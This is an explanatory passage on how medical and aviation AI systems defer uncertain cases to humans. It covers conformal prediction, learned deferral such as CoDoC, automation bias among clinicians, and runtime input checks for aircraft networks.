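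The guarantee covers all patients together, including those the hospital passes to a doctor, so the error rate among the remaining patients can be higher than the guarantee suggests. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses, and the network lists both for 50 of 100 patients. Those 50 sets must contain the right answer, so the ten failures that the guarantee allows can all fall among the 50 patients with a single answer. The network would then be wrong for 20% of the patients for whom the hospital relies on it.

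Coverage can also vary between groups. *Beyond Heuristics*, which applies conformal prediction to chemistry, warns that a model's prediction sets may include the right answer too often for drug-like compounds and too rarely for pollutants, even though the overall rate is correct. Mondrian conformal prediction calibrates each class separately, but it needs enough past cases of every class. The sets can also be unhelpful. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared them with several experts' diagnoses of the same cells and found that they often included unlikely diagnoses.

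### Why distribution shift breaks the guarantee

If a hospital buys a scanner that produces blurrier images, new scans will tend to have larger misfits than the old ones. The new scan is then more likely than the others to have the largest misfit, so the argument fails.

*A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* tested four conformal methods on pancreatic cancers from a different group of patients. All four aimed for 95% coverage, but none exceeded about 85%, even though the researchers had tried to correct for the shift.

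A hospital can restore the guarantee by calibrating with its own cases. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* recalibrated with 1,000 images from an outside dataset and tested on another 1,000. The prediction sets contained the correct cell type 90.2% of the time, against a target of 90%.

However, recalibrating a network can leave much of the work to a doctor. *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis* tested several networks on eye scans from new sites. At one site, a network's coverage was 75%. Recalibrating with 10% of that site's scans raised coverage to 95% but cut the share of patients who got a single answer from 95% to 21%. A doctor would have had to look at the other 79%.

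A rise in the share of unclear cases can also warn that coverage has fallen. *The dashboard says “perfect”* used data from a different year to test models that detect attacks on computer networks. Coverage fell from 90% to between 2% and 38%, but the share of cases without a single answer rose sharply in every trial. A hospital could watch for such a rise without knowing any diagnoses. But a steady share doesn't guarantee that coverage has held, since the eye-scan network still gave single answers for 95% of patients when its coverage had dropped to 75%.

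### Learning when the doctor would do better

Confidence thresholds and conformal prediction don't account for how well a doctor would do on the same case. If the network is unsure about a scan that doctors also find difficult, passing it to a doctor achieves little. In learned deferral, developers use past cases assessed by both the network and doctors to estimate whether the network or a doctor is more likely to be right about a new case.

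CoDoC, from Google and DeepMind, is an early medical example. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) describes the system. For each past case, CoDoC needs only the network's score, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis. It estimates how accurate the network and the clinician are at each score, and passes a new case to the clinician if the clinician has done better at that score. The breast-screening estimates came from 12,169 past cases, of which only 243 were cancers, so many different cut-offs would have fitted the data equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores.

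The main test used past mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer. In Britain, two readers assess each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

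In both CoDoC rows, the readers assessed the mammograms that CoDoC passed on. The last version did slightly better than the readers alone on both measures, and Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC could reduce the readers' work by 66%. The version that found more cancers would have detected about 14 more than the readers alone, with about 250 more false alarms. That is about 18 more false alarms for each extra cancer, which is worthwhile if doctors would recall a woman whose risk of cancer is about 5%.

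Learned deferral can't help if the network and the doctor do poorly on the same cases, or if the confidence score doesn't identify the difficult cases. CoDoC reduced false alarms in tuberculosis screening for three of five commercial products. For the other two, the team showed that no rule based on the confidence score could have made a significant difference.

### Newer systems

More recent research supports the view that doctors and networks have different strengths. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, and the network was better at recognising early scarring of the liver. When a model chose between the radiologists and the network, radiologists had to assess 74–92% fewer scans.

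*DeferredSeg* (2026) applies deferral to outlining structures in medical images. Experts helped more where the network had more room to improve. On images of brain growth, the overlap between its outlines and the correct ones rose from 83% to 87% with one expert and to 89% with three. On a set of eye images, where the network already scored 97%, experts added less than one percentage point.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested deferral on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The network alone was right 92.0% of the time, and the radiologists 91.9%. Choosing between the two gave no improvement. But when the system could also choose a radiologist with AI help, its accuracy rose to 97.5%, and it passed 38% of decisions to radiologists.

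The system achieved this without using the X-ray. A version given only the condition in question, one of 14, did as well as any other. Such a rule always makes the same choice for a given condition, so a hospital could print it as a 14-line list for doctors to check against their own experience. Doctors can therefore see how the cases are divided even if they can't see how the network reaches its predictions.

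The size of the improvement needs confirmation. The dataset is small, and the researchers pooled the radiologists' readings to represent one average expert, whereas a hospital would send each scan to a particular radiologist. They found similar improvements in two larger datasets, but they had to simulate the readings in those with AI help.

### How doctors respond to a deferred case

CoDoC's developers assumed that clinicians would read a deferred scan the same way they had before the system existed. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) say in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that they used only historical data and did not test the system in real clinics.

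*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients like those in the team's earlier study of heat maps. Each patient could have any of three conditions. Some clinicians saw all of a network's predictions. For others, the system withheld the wrong ones and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The results below are for the conditions whose predictions the system identified as likely to do harm.

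| What the clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The network's predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions removed almost all the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more of the needed ones than they did without AI. They may have taken the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The network's predictions for the other conditions, which they could still see, may also have drawn their attention away from the deferred one.

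The researchers knew the true diagnoses, so their system could withhold every wrong prediction. A real system would let some through, and automation bias would add to the harm. The results suggest that training might help. Compared with working without AI, clinicians who had used decision-support software before missed 2 percentage points more of the needed treatments, while the rest missed 13 points more. But the study was too small to establish this difference, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

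These results affect the calculation of net benefit. In the invented example, the doctor treated 24 of the 30 ill patients with middling scores. If the message about deferral reduced this to 20, the net benefit of dividing the cases would fall from 0.078 to 0.074. That is still higher than the net benefit of using the network alone, but a hospital should measure how its doctors perform on deferred cases instead of using their past results.

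### When the pilot has seconds

Deferral can be less useful in an aircraft than in radiology, because a pilot who has to take over from a network may have only seconds, while a radiologist can usually read a deferred mammogram the next day.

*DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to check each of a network's answers during a flight. The system makes 1,000 slightly altered copies of the input and counts how many get the same answer as the original. If enough do, it accepts the answer. Otherwise, it flags the input for a human expert. The idea is that a correct answer should stay the same when the input changes slightly, while an input that someone has altered to fool the network is usually close to inputs that get different answers.

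The team tested DEM on everyday photographs, not aircraft data. With one network, it accepted 99% of genuine pictures of frogs and flagged 99% of the altered images that the network classified as frogs. For cats, it flagged 91% of the altered images but accepted only 51% of the genuine pictures. Katz and colleagues say the results as a whole do not meet aviation's certification standards. They also removed every unaltered photograph that the network had misclassified, so the test doesn't show whether DEM catches ordinary mistakes. DEM would probably have missed the LED network's errors if small changes to a motor's readings did not change that network's answer.

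The check takes less than three thousandths of a second on a laptop, so the delay comes from the person. Suppose a network is guiding an aircraft towards a runway, and the system flags its output at 200 feet. At a typical descent rate of 700 feet a minute, the aircraft would reach the ground in about 17 seconds. In that time, the pilot would have to notice the warning, work out where the runway is and decide what to do. The MCAS crashes showed that it is dangerous to assume pilots will diagnose a fault quickly.

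An aircraft therefore needs a fallback that works without a diagnosis. Near the runway, the system could follow a written rule to stop the descent and climb if the network's position estimate is unreliable. This fallback is a manual method, and engineers can test it separately from the network. It only has to keep the aircraft safe until the crew can try again or go to another airport. A Safety Net's exception table serves a similar purpose in collision avoidance.

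Even a safe fallback is a problem if it takes over too often. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 1,200 during a two-minute approach. If the system wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would raise about 12 false flags on every approach, and hardly any aircraft would land. Engineers could require several flags in a row before the aircraft climbs. But consecutive pictures are very similar, so one patch of glare could still cause a long run of false flags, and waiting for each extra picture uses up some of the 17 seconds.

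The time available varies within each field too. A doctor treating a cardiac arrest can't wait for a specialist to review a deferred case, so they need a written procedure to follow immediately. If the helicopter weight estimator flags its own output, the crew already have the manual total.
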